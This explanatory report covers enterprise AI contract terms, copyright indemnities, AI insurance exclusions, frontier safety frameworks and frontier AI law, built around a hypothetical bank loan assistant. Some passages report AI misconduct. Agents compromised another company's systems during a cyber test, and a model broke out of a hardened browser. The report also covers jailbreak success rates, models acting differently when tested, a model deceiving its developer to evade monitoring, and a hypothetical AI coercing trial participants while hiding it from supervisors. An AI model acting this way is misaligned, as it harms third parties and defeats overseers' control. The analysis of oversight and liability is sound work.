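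OpenAI offers slightly more. In the May 2025 version of its services agreement, OpenAI warrants that the service will match its documentation in all material respects. A customer could have a claim if a documented feature didn't work, but probably not if the model misread a tax return, because OpenAI expressly does not promise accurate output.

The exclusion of indirect loss rules out claims for costs that are one or more steps removed from a failure. If the loan-file assistant broke down, the cost of paying staff to redo its work would probably be a direct loss, while the lost profit on mortgages the bank did not issue that month would be an indirect one. Lawyers often dispute where the line falls, so some contracts list examples. Anthropic's list includes lost revenue, lost data and the cost of buying a substitute service.

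Anthropic and OpenAI both cap liability for direct losses at the amount the customer paid in the previous 12 months. The cap also protects the customer from large claims by the vendor. OpenAI's 2025 agreement lifts the cap for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. Anthropic's has no such exception, although the law may not let a company limit its liability for deliberate harm. OpenAI's agreement dated 1 January 2026 keeps the cap, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms.

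### From disclaimers to indemnities

In March 2023 OpenAI's general terms still required customers to defend OpenAI against claims arising from their use of its service, including claims over the output. If a publisher had sued a bank over a paragraph the model wrote, the bank would have had no promise of help from OpenAI, and might have had to pay OpenAI's legal fees as well as its own.

By September 2023, authors and artists were suing AI developers, and business customers worried that they would be next. That month Microsoft promised to defend customers of its Copilot products against copyright claims. In November it extended the promise to Azure OpenAI customers that used the guardrails it required, partly, it said, because customers were concerned about such claims. IBM announced protection for its own models in late September. Google changed its generative AI terms on 12 October, according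 to Google Cloud's change log, and OpenAI followed in November.

Adobe and Shutterstock had also offered protection by the end of the year, according to JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*. Anthropic's indemnity took effect on 1 January 2024 for API customers and shortly afterwards for customers using Claude through Amazon's cloud, according to Durner's *Anthropic Indemnification*. Hardly any developer had offered an indemnity before, but within about four months it became a standard part of enterprise contracts.

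### Six indemnities compared

A bank would want cover for copyright claims over both the training data and the output. An author might object that the developer copied her book to build the model, or that the model reproduced a passage from it for a customer.

| Vendor | Date of terms | Claims about training data | Claims about output | Other companies' models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | June 2026 | Not named in its copyright commitment | Covered | Some carry extra terms from their makers |
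| Google Cloud | July 2026 | Covered | Covered if unmodified | Excluded |
| OpenAI | May 2025 (agreement), November 2026 (output) | Not named | Covered | Content from third-party offerings excluded |
| Anthropic | November 2026 | Covered | Covered | Takes no responsibility for third-party features |
| AWS | 2025 | Covered | Covered for Amazon's own models and some other services | Excluded |
| IBM | 2025 | Covered | Covered for Granite on IBM's platform | Excluded |

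All six vendors keep these indemnities outside the liability cap, so a vendor could owe far more than the customer ever paid it.

OpenAI's coverage of claims about training data is less clear than it used to be. An older version of its *Business Terms* expressly covered them. The 2025 agreement covers claims that "the Services infringe" intellectual property, which might include claims about training data, but it doesn't mention them. OpenAI also agreed in 2025 not to reduce its output indemnity materially without the customer's written consent. Anthropic can change its terms for all customers on 30 days' notice, though not retroactively.

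Buyers can also wrongly assume that the large cloud platform billing them accepts liability for every model it sells. Google's platform offers models from many developers, but the only foundation models on Google Cloud's list of indemnified services are Google's own, such as Gemini and Veo. Google disclaims all liability for other companies' models. In March 2024, customers who bought Claude through Google's cloud paid Google but accepted a separate contract from Anthropic (2024). According to Microsoft, xAI can enforce its own usage policy against customers who choose its Grok models on Microsoft's platform.

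The exclusions matter as much as the promise of cover. Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all exclude claims where the customer knew or should have known that its use of the output infringed someone's rights, as well as trademark claims over output used in trade. Google also withdraws cover if the customer keeps using the output after the rights holder complains.

Customers can also lose cover by editing the output. Google covers only unmodified output. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) exclude output that somebody has modified or combined with another company's products. Read literally, those terms could exclude much of what the loan-file assistant produces, because the application vendor combines the model with its own software and loan officers are supposed to correct the drafts. Anthropic's narrower exclusion applies only to the extent that the claim arises from the customer's changes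 or from the combination, so a customer that corrected a borrower's name would still be covered.

Google, OpenAI and AWS also withdraw cover from customers who switch off or ignore the relevant filters. Microsoft has the most detailed conditions. Under its *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations*, a company that builds a product on the Azure OpenAI service has to give the model a standing instruction to avoid infringing copyright. It also has to test the product for copied text, deal with any significant copying it finds and keep a report. Products for open-ended writing also need a filter that blocks known protected text and another that blocks attempts to get around the model's restrictions.

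If a publisher sues, the company must show Microsoft that it met every condition. Berry (2025), an analyst at Directions on Microsoft, expects few customers to manage this. The conditions are lighter for products such as Microsoft's Copilots, whose safety systems the customer can't change. A bank buying a product like the loan-file assistant could ask the application vendor for the test report before signing, because a vendor that can't find it may have no protection from Microsoft to pass on.

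### What a $3 million contract pays

Suppose the bank pays the loan-assistant vendor $3 million a year under a typical contract, which caps the vendor's liability at 12 months' fees but leaves its copyright indemnity uncapped. Three things then go wrong.

First, a publisher sues the bank because the assistant's summaries contain passages from its guides to property valuation. The defence costs $2 million and the court awards the publisher $10 million. The vendor pays all $12 million, four times its annual fee. But if the assistant had copied the passages from an appraisal in the bank's loan file, the vendor could refuse to pay, because indemnities usually exclude claims that arise from the customer's input.

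Next, a faulty update makes the assistant misread applicants' incomes for several months. The bank makes 300 loans it would otherwise have refused and loses an average of $100,000 on each, or $30 million in total. It also spends $10 million compensating people it wrongly turned down. The vendor never promised accurate output, so it may owe nothing for this $40 million loss. If the bank can prove that the vendor broke some other promise, such as to give notice of updates, the bank can recover at most $3 million, or 7.5% of the loss.

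Finally, an attacker steals the files of 40,000 applicants from the vendor. The bank spends $8 million investigating the theft, notifying the applicants and monitoring their credit. It can recover up to $3 million if the vendor broke its security or confidentiality promises, but possibly nothing if the vendor kept them. OpenAI's agreement also lets the customer claim indirect losses if OpenAI breaks its security promises. This wouldn't help the bank, because its direct costs already exceed the cap.

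| Event | Bank's loss | Vendor pays | Bank bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright suit | $12 million | $12 million | Nothing |
| Wrong lending decisions | $40 million | $0–3 million | $37–40 million |
| Data leak | $8 million | $0–3 million | $5–8 million |

OpenAI's cap applies to its total liability under the agreement, so with similar wording, a single $3 million limit could apply to the lending errors and the leak combined. The cap also depends on what the customer has already paid. If the bank paid monthly and the leak happened after four months, the limit would be only $1 million.

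A bank with some bargaining power can ask for a higher liability cap for data breaches. A cap of three times the annual fee would cover all the losses from the leak, but only 22.5% of the lending losses. The 2023 interagency guidance on third parties advises banks to consider whether a vendor's liability cap is in proportion to the potential loss. A $3 million cap on a tool that can cause $40 million of bad lending is hard to justify under that guidance, unless the bank has other controls, such as loan officers who actually check the files.

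The model's developer probably won't cover the shortfall. Anthropic, for example, indemnifies its customer, which here is the application vendor, and has no contract with the bank. The bank therefore relies on the vendor's indemnity. If the vendor is a start-up with $5 million in cash, that indemnity may be worth about $5 million, even though it is uncapped.

### When the customer has to indemnify the vendor

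Hospitals can face worse terms, because errors in their work can injure people. Microsoft's June 2026 terms define "High-Risk Use" as any use in which a failure of the online service could cause death, serious injury, or physical or environmental damage. Customers who use the service this way do so at their own risk. They must also indemnify Microsoft against any resulting claims, even claims that Microsoft was negligent, and no liability cap applies.

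Suppose a hospital builds its own tool for writing clinical notes on Microsoft's cloud, the model drops the word "no" from "no history of seizures", and a patient is injured. If the patient sued both the hospital and Microsoft, the hospital might have to pay any damages Microsoft owed and Microsoft's legal costs, as well as its own. The hospital could argue that the clinician who signed the note caused the injury, but Microsoft would reply that the terms required the hospital to design its system so that a failure of the service didn't endanger anyone.

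Google avoids the question of who pays for harm to patients by forbidding customers to use its generative AI services for clinical purposes, although it allows scheduling and other administrative work. A hospital should ask whether an AI note writer counts as clinical or administrative. OpenAI's general service terms exclude diagnosis and treatment from its services' intended uses. OpenAI also sells a version of ChatGPT for health care, but tells clinicians to verify its information and not to rely mainly on it for decisions about a patient.

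The terms for newer products take the same approach. Customers of OpenAI's financial services products remain responsible for the decisions they make with them. Customers who use its agents are responsible for supervising them and for what they do, including any purchases they make. If a bank's agent paid the wrong supplier, the bank would have to try to get the money back.

### Why vendors cover copyright but not errors

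Vendors promise to cover buyers against copyright claims, a risk that the vendor controls and can estimate, but leave them with the consequences of wrong output. The developer chooses the training data and builds the filters that block copied text. It also has its own reasons to fight copyright claims, since a ruling against one customer could encourage suits against the others. Rights holders have mostly sued developers rather than their customers, so the promise has probably cost little so far compared with the sales it helped to win.

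The cost of a wrong output depends on what the customer does with it. If the assistant misreads an income figure in a training exercise, nobody loses anything, but the same mistake in a mortgage file could cost $100,000. The developer charges the same few cents in both cases and can't tell them apart, while the bank knows how it is using each output and can decide how much checking it needs. If developers had to pay for every bad loan, they would have to charge far more or forbid customers from using the system for lending.

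This argument is reasonable, but only the developer can make the model itself more accurate, and the developer has less financial reason to do so if customers pay for the model's errors. Competition gives the developer another reason, though mainly to fix the errors that customers notice.

Data leaks don't quite fit the pattern, because the vendor controls its own security yet still caps what it will pay. One explanation is that a single break-in could expose every customer's files at once, and a vendor that had promised them all unlimited compensation might not survive. Copyright claims could also arrive together, as Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors suggests, so a vendor that is confident it can estimate that risk may be wrong.

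### Insurance that doesn't mention AI

A bank that can't recover a loss from its vendor may turn to an insurer. For years, most business insurance policies neither explicitly covered nor excluded AI, which insurers call "silent" coverage. If a policy covers professional mistakes in general, a customer can argue that it covers a mistake made with the help of AI.

Which losses insurance covers depends on the type of policy. General liability insurance mainly covers injuries to other people, damage to their property, and certain other harms such as defamation. Professional liability insurance covers claims that a company did its job badly. Both pay for claims by other people, so neither would normally cover the $30 million the bank lost on its own bad loans. A professional liability policy might cover part of the $10 million the bank paid to rejected applicants. The vendor's professional liability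 policy might also pay the bank's claim against the vendor, which is why banks often require vendors to carry one.

Silent coverage has been expensive for insurers before. In 2017 the NotPetya malware shut down thousands of computers at the drug company Merck, which claimed about $1.4 billion under its property insurance. The insurers argued that the attack was an act of war, which the policies excluded. New Jersey courts ruled for Merck, and the remaining insurers settled in January 2024. Insurers had meanwhile begun to exclude cyber losses explicitly from property policies and sell cyber cover separately, and many now want to do the same with AI.

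### The new exclusions

Verisk, a data company, writes standard policy wording that many American insurers use. Since January 2026 it has offered them three optional clauses that exclude generative AI:

| Form | Policy it changes | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury that arise from generative AI |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Only personal and advertising injury, such as defamation and some copyright claims |
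| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations liability | Injury and property damage that arise from generative AI |

The forms define generative AI as a system that is trained on data and can create content such as text, images or code. The AI note writer clearly qualifies, while a program that only scores transactions for fraud probably doesn't. If the patient with the wrong seizure history sued the vendor, an insurer that had added CG 35 08 to the vendor's products policy could refuse to pay. These forms don't change the hospital's malpractice insurance, which is a separate policy.

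W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, has written a broader exclusion for professional liability policies and directors' and officers' policies. It removes cover for claims connected with "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI, generative or not. This exclusion is more worrying for the bank in the loan-file example, because professional liability insurance is the policy most likely to pay for a vendor's mistake. A vendor could show the bank a certificate for $20 million of this insurance even though the exclusion removed cover for the vendor's only product.

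Less is known about how often insurers use these clauses. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities. AIG told the newspaper it had no plans to use its exclusions then. Insurers often file wording they later add to only some policies, and they don't usually publish how many policies contain it. A buyer can find out whether its own policy has an exclusion only by reading the endorsements, the pages at the back that change the main policy.

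### Insurers' reasons and policyholders' replies

Insurers set prices from past losses, and generative AI has a short history. When a model's own developer can't fully explain its behaviour, insurers also find it hard to judge how often it will fail. But they worry most that many customers will make claims at the same time.

An insurer that covers 1,000 banks, each with a 1% chance of a $10 million loss in a given year, should expect to pay about $100 million a year. If the banks' losses are independent, the total will nearly always be below $200 million, and the insurer can set its premiums accordingly. If all the banks use the same model and a faulty update affects them together, the insurer will pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. The average is the same, but the $10 billion payout could bankrupt the insurer. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told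 the Financial Times that the industry could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but not thousands of simultaneous losses caused by one AI provider's mistake.

Lawyers for policyholders reply that the exclusions take away cover that companies have long paid for. Banks could misjudge an applicant's income before they used AI, and their professional liability policies covered the resulting claims. The lawyers also object that the wording is too broad, because ordinary office software now contains AI and an insurer with an exclusion like Berkley's could look for AI's involvement in almost any claim. If the assistant misread a tax return and a loan officer then failed to open the original, the insurer could blame the AI for the loss while the bank blamed the officer.

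American courts generally make the insurer prove that an exclusion applies, and they interpret unclear wording in the policyholder's favour. But a bank might wait years for a ruling, and courts often give a broad reading to the phrase "arising out of", which many exclusions use.

The insurers' case is strong when one failure hits thousands of customers at once, but weak for a single misread file, which resembles the human errors they already cover. They could exclude or limit only the losses that one model failure causes across many customers. This would address their main worry and leave most ordinary mistakes insured, though they would still have to work out which losses had the same cause.

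### Policies written for AI

Some insurers now sell policies that expressly cover AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI products since 2018. In one arrangement, a vendor guarantees its customers a certain level of accuracy, and Munich Re reimburses the vendor if it has to pay because the product falls short. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, launched a policy backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London that covers legal claims when an AI product performs worse than expected. AIUC also offers cover tied to its AIUC-1 certificate.

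Cyber insurers have also added wording that confirms cover for some attacks involving AI, such as when a criminal uses a fake voice to persuade an employee to transfer money. In March 2025 Google arranged for Beazley, Chubb and Munich Re to offer its cloud customers insurance that expressly includes certain AI losses. This insurance could cover some of the losses that Google's own contract doesn't, but the customer pays the premium.

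A performance policy comes closest to covering the loan-file bank's largest loss. The insurer might test the assistant on closed loan files, find wrong income figures in 1% of them, and agree to pay if a later test finds more than 2%. The bank's validator could supply her 300 files, but the test would need a larger sample. In 300 files, an assistant with a true error rate of 1% would make more than six errors, and so exceed the 2% limit, about 3% of the time by chance, and the insurer wouldn't want to pay in those cases.

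Such a policy would pay only up to its limit and might exclude losses that began before the test revealed the problem. The buyer also has to keep the product within the conditions the insurer tested, so a new model version could require a new assessment. Before relying on any of this insurance, the bank should ask the vendor for the full policy, including its endorsements, and check that the limit isn't shared among all the vendor's customers.

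## What do developers do about catastrophic risk, and do enterprise vendors take part?

Contracts and insurance matter only after a loss. To prevent a catastrophe, frontier developers rely mostly on frontier safety frameworks, which are their own rules for dangerous capabilities. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first framework that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published one by March 2025. A few of these companies sell mainly to businesses.

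### How OpenAI handled GPT-6 Astra

A framework begins with a list of dangerous capabilities and a threshold for each. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model reaches "Critical", the highest cyber threshold, if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal.

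GPT-6 Astra is the first model OpenAI has placed at that level, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into attacks. Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

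If the model had done poorly, the result would have been harder to interpret, because somebody with better tools might later get better results from it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written for regulators, therefore treats a single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do.

Once a model crosses the threshold, OpenAI has to add safeguards, including some meant to stop attackers from using it. When testers tried to trick Astra into helping with forbidden cyber tasks, it refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who made 20 attempts would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore also screens requests with separate programs, monitors riskier accounts across conversations, and limits the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers.

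Other safeguards are for cases where the model attacks something on its own. In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's agents were taking a cyber test when they compromised another company's systems. OpenAI later reran the hardest tasks from that test with decoy targets nearby. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the decoys in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI's announcement didn't include the number of runs, so it is hard to judge how much Astra's perfect score proves. A model might also behave better because it recognises a test, a problem that Anthropic expects to grow.

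A thief who stole Astra's weights could run the model without most of these protections. OpenAI's security measures include encryption, approval by several people before anyone gets access, and detailed logs. The company cites SOC 2 Type 2 audits and ISO/IEC 27001 certification as evidence that its controls work, the same evidence it shows banks. These are relevant here only if they cover the research systems that hold unreleased weights.

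OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach and held back a large training run until 28 August. It released Astra on 3 September, first to selected organisations. Business and enterprise customers and API developers would get it within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The loan-file assistant could therefore run on a model that OpenAI classes as Critical for cyberattacks.

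The last step is to report the risks. OpenAI summarised them on release day in its *Safety overview* (2026) and promised more detail in a system card. It also considers every six months whether its reports on its most capable models need updating.

### Promises that a company can rewrite

OpenAI chose the thresholds, ran the tests and judged the results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) compares this kind of arrangement to companies "checking their own homework". OpenAI can also change the rules, and it began rewriting its framework in August, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The rewrite might make the rules stricter, but a company can also loosen them.

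Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, but it replaced that approach in February 2026, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. For example, it recommends that once AI can do the work of a developer's entire research staff, the developer should be able to show that even a top-tier state couldn't cause a catastrophe with stolen model weights. At that stage, Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious security research projects, log all critical development work and publish its findings.

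Anthropic's reason is that if a careful developer stops alone, the least careful ones set the pace. That could well be true, but it means outsiders can't hold Anthropic to the higher standard. The company has at least been open about small lapses. In 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days late, and it extended the interval between rounds from three months to six (policy history in Anthropic, 2026).

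### What the law adds

Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws too, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The EU's AI Act also imposes duties on developers, and the safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes how to meet them.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
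|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Computing power used in training | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 operations |
| Annual revenue | More than $500 million for the main duties | More than $500 million for the main duties | No minimum |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

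California's law, as published in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping control, or committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

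A large developer must send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months. It must report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count as such an incident even if nobody is hurt. These duties cover dangers that arise before a model is sold, which a bank's questionnaire usually doesn't cover.

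Developers set their own thresholds, though, much as a vendor certified to ISO/IEC 42001 sets its own limit for acceptable errors. California requires them to describe those thresholds and keep to them. Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that a model doesn't have to meet any substantive standard before release. A developer can also keep the document it uses to comply with the law separate from its more ambitious one. OpenAI uses the *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with SB 53 and describes the *Preparedness Framework* as sometimes going beyond the law. Anthropic also handles SB 53's requirements in separate documents. The promises that California can most easily enforce may therefore not be the most demanding ones.

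New York brought its law close to California's in March. The amendment adopted California's revenue test and cut the largest fine from $30 million to $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. It also gave the state's Department of Financial Services broad powers to make and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That department already supervises banks and insurers, so the same agency will oversee the developers and some of the buyers.

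Congress could override the state laws. A draft bill from June would do so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

The EU goes further than the states. The safety chapter of its Code requires developers to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. For each model, the developer gives the Commission's AI Office a report explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself, order changes, restrict or withdraw the model, and impose fines. The EU could fine a developer with $10 billion in revenue up to $300 million, while California's maximum is $1 million for a single violation.

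### Which vendors fall outside

The application vendors that banks and hospitals mostly deal with, such as Epic, UiPath and the maker of the loan-file assistant, generally don't train models on this scale. Some adapt a frontier developer's model with further training, but California counts a company as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, computing power above the threshold. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original.

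IBM easily passes the revenue test but not the computing test. It trained Granite on 768 chips for 120 days. Even if each chip had performed about 10^15 operations a second throughout, roughly the maximum for such chips in ordinary training, the total would be 8 × 10^24, which is below the EU's threshold and less than a tenth of California's. Wan and colleagues note that AI21 once disclosed using 6 × 10^23 operations, about 1/170 of California's threshold.

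Cohere's reported revenue for 2025 was well below $500 million, so California's main duties wouldn't apply to it even if it trained a much larger model. Mistral probably has to follow the EU's rules for the most capable models. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training Mistral Large 2 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold but below those of the American states.

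Microsoft and Amazon both train their own models and sell access to other companies' models. If either trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, California's full duties apply to that company. But when Amazon sells access to Claude, Anthropic is the company that must have a framework for it.

IBM and Writer signed the whole EU Code, but its safety chapter applies only to developers of models with "systemic risk", mainly those above the computing threshold. A company can therefore sign the Code and still have no duty to test whether its model would help someone make a biological weapon, so a signature might reassure a buyer more than it should.

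### Five vendors after Seoul

Some enterprise vendors had promised to do more than these laws require. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Amazon, Cohere, IBM, Microsoft and Mistral, made voluntary commitments on frontier AI safety. Each promised to publish a framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework was to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

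| Vendor | Published framework | Main rule for its own models | Sells other developers' frontier models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | February 2025 | No release past a dangerous-capability threshold without safeguards | Yes, including Claude |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | A pause if it can't reduce a high or critical risk enough | Yes, including OpenAI's models |
| Cohere | February 2025 | No significant decline from its earlier models in safety tests | Not a main part of its business |
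| IBM | Not on METR's lists | A minimum average score on a general safety test | Yes, it builds Claude into some of its software |
| Mistral | Not on METR's lists | The EU safety chapter, for its largest models | Not a main part of its business |

Amazon's and Microsoft's frameworks resemble those of the frontier developers. Amazon set thresholds for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and automated AI research. A model crosses the weapons threshold if it could give a non-expert enough help to reliably produce and use such a weapon. In 2025 Amazon tested Nova Premier, then its most capable model, against all three thresholds and concluded that it was safe to release. Microsoft tracks similar dangers, but includes advanced autonomy instead of automated AI research. It runs quick tests on its most capable models, then examines the high scorers in more depth.

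Cohere published a framework on time, but describes it as an approach to helping enterprises build safe and secure products for their own customers (Cohere, 2025). Cohere launches a model when tests show no significant decline in safety or security from its previous models. This rule would catch a model that had become easier to trick into leaking customer data, but it could miss one that had become much better at virology, because nobody would count that as a decline. Successive models could become steadily more dangerous in this way without any of them failing.

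METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, updated later in 2025, still listed twelve companies, and IBM and Mistral still weren't among them. IBM has a high transparency score, but its rule for releasing Granite models doesn't include a threshold for any catastrophic capability. Mistral may have given the EU a framework under the Code, which requires developers to publish only a summary, and only where needed to manage the risks.

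### The argument for present risks

Cohere (2025) connected its framework to "real-world risks" and the needs of enterprise customers, such as keeping their data and intellectual property secure. The argument for this focus is that a vendor knows its customers and can see what goes wrong for them. A bank's assistant might leak tax returns, follow instructions hidden in a payslip or treat one group of applicants unfairly. These things already happen, and a vendor can measure them. Estimates of how much a language model would help a terrorist are much less certain, and they depend on who can use the model and what other resources they have. A small company that spends its testing budget on bioweapons risk has less left to test for the failures its customers will experience.

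IBM has reached a similar position through different reasoning. In 2023 Christina Montgomery, then its chief privacy officer, told a US Senate committee that governments should regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. On this view, lending software needs strict rules because it affects applicants, while the same model may be harmless in another product. IBM also promotes small models for specific business tasks.

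Both arguments work well for the loan-file assistant but are less convincing for catastrophic risk, because someone planning an attack won't register it as a high-risk use. Cohere's customers are mostly companies that have signed contracts, which makes misuse less likely. But Cohere also lets customers run its models on their own servers, where it can't monitor for misuse the way OpenAI does. IBM and Mistral let anyone download the weights of many of their models, and a user can remove a downloaded model's safeguards with further training. The vendor can't recall a downloaded model that turns out to be dangerous, so testing before release matters more than it does for a model the developer can switch off.

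Small models probably pose little catastrophic risk today, but that may not last. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of language performance had been halving about every eight months. If that continued, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using a tenth of the computing power after a little over two years, and a hundredth after about four and a half. A model trained with a hundredth would be below both the EU's and California's thresholds. Smaller companies can also train their models on a frontier model's answers, which may transfer some of its abilities more cheaply.

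California's legislature wrote in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, might pose significant catastrophic risk in future and require another law. From January 2027, a state agency must recommend each year whether to update SB 53's definitions, but the legislature would have to make any changes.

### When a vendor needs a framework

A company that rents a model and builds loan software on it can reasonably do without a framework of its own. It can't measure the model's dangerous capabilities better than the developer can, and it can't secure weights it doesn't hold. It should still keep the developer's protections switched on and report suspicious use. OpenAI's monitor, for example, stops an API customer's task when it detects signs that Astra is doing something unauthorised, and OpenAI warns that this will sometimes stop legitimate work. A vendor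 that wants uninterrupted service might be tempted to switch to a model with weaker monitoring.

For a model the size of Granite, a short framework would be enough. IBM could state how much computing power it used, compare the model's scientific and cyber abilities with those of older models already in wide use, and name the result that would trigger full testing. The lack of such a document is a minor safety gap, but it clearly breaks the promise IBM made in Seoul. Cost is not much of an excuse, even for a smaller company, because METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a free template, based mainly on the EU's safety chapter.

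Mistral's gap is more serious because its largest models are probably above the EU's threshold and it gives away the weights of many of its models. Cohere would mainly need to add an absolute limit to its rule about decline, such as a level of biological knowledge above which it would not give a customer the model's weights.

Amazon and Microsoft have the frameworks they promised, but Amazon's applies to models that Amazon develops, and much of what both companies sell comes from other developers. A cloud company that runs another developer's frontier model may have to protect the model's weights, and it can see patterns of use that the developer can't. The developer's framework therefore depends partly on the cloud company's security and monitoring. Amazon and Microsoft could publish what they require before they host a model at OpenAI's Critical level, who watches for misuse, and whether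 the host or the developer can shut the model down.

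## Do customers, contracts and insurers give developers reason to prevent a catastrophe?

The bank with the loan-file assistant negotiates over misread incomes and stolen files because it would have to pay for them. Most victims of a catastrophe would have no contract with the developer to negotiate. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders a negative externality. The standard remedy is to make whoever creates the risk pay for the harm, usually by letting victims sue. This works when a factory poisons a well, but the damage from a catastrophe could exceed what any developer can pay.

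### The judgment-proof problem

Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it can't pay what a court orders it to pay. Suppose a catastrophe would do harm H, measured in dollars, and a precaution would lower its probability by d. Then:

- society gains d × H
- the developer gains at most d × min(H, A + I)

Here A is the developer's assets, I is its insurance, and "min" means the smaller of the two amounts in the brackets.

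For example, better protection for a model's weights might cut the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe from 0.3% to 0.2%, so d is 0.001. On average, society gains $1 billion, while a developer that could pay only $100 billion gains at most $100 million. If the protection costs $300 million, it is worth the money for society, but the developer loses at least $200 million on average by buying it.

| Harm | Gain to society | Most a developer with $100 billion gains | Most a developer with $5 billion gains |
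|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $10 million | $10 million | $5 million |
| $100 billion | $100 million | $100 million | $5 million |
| $1 trillion | $1 billion | $100 million | $5 million |

The developer's real gain is probably smaller. Victims might be unable to prove that the model caused their losses, or a court might blame only the person who misused it. Insurance adds to the gain only if the insurer charges less when the developer takes the precaution. A catastrophe could ruin the developer's business without any lawsuit, but this possibility doesn't raise the limit much because shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth. The formula leaves out conscience, which may matter a lot to some developers' staff.

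*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) considered which developers could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that any company can insure commercially. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft easily could, smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not, and it was unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic could. Anthropic has since raised $107.3 billion in its November stock market listing, according to PYMNTS's *Barclays, Citadel and BNY Put Anthropic’s Claude to Work* (2026), although another report put the figure at $81.3 billion. With either sum, it could probably pay $20 billion but not $1 trillion.

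The $3 million liability cap in the bank's contract does not limit claims by people who never agreed to it. Someone whose water supply fails after a cyberattack can sue for the full loss. A contract can still affect who finally pays. If a hospital has agreed to indemnify its cloud provider for high-risk uses, the provider can pass a victim's claim on to the hospital, which has much less money.

### Punishing near misses

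Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed making developers pay for catastrophes that almost happened. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) starts with strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its system causes even if it was careful. This gives developers a reason to look for better safety practices. They have little reason to do so under negligence, the more usual rule, because a developer that follows established practice owes nothing.

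Some harms would still be too large to pay for. Weil proposes punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation, for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, so each participant receives another $20 million in punitive damages.

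American courts would have to change their rules to do this. They normally reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, and are reluctant to set them at large multiples of the compensation. In the drug trial, the multiple is 200. Weil thinks state courts have the power to make the change, but would prefer legislation because developers need to know the rules in advance.

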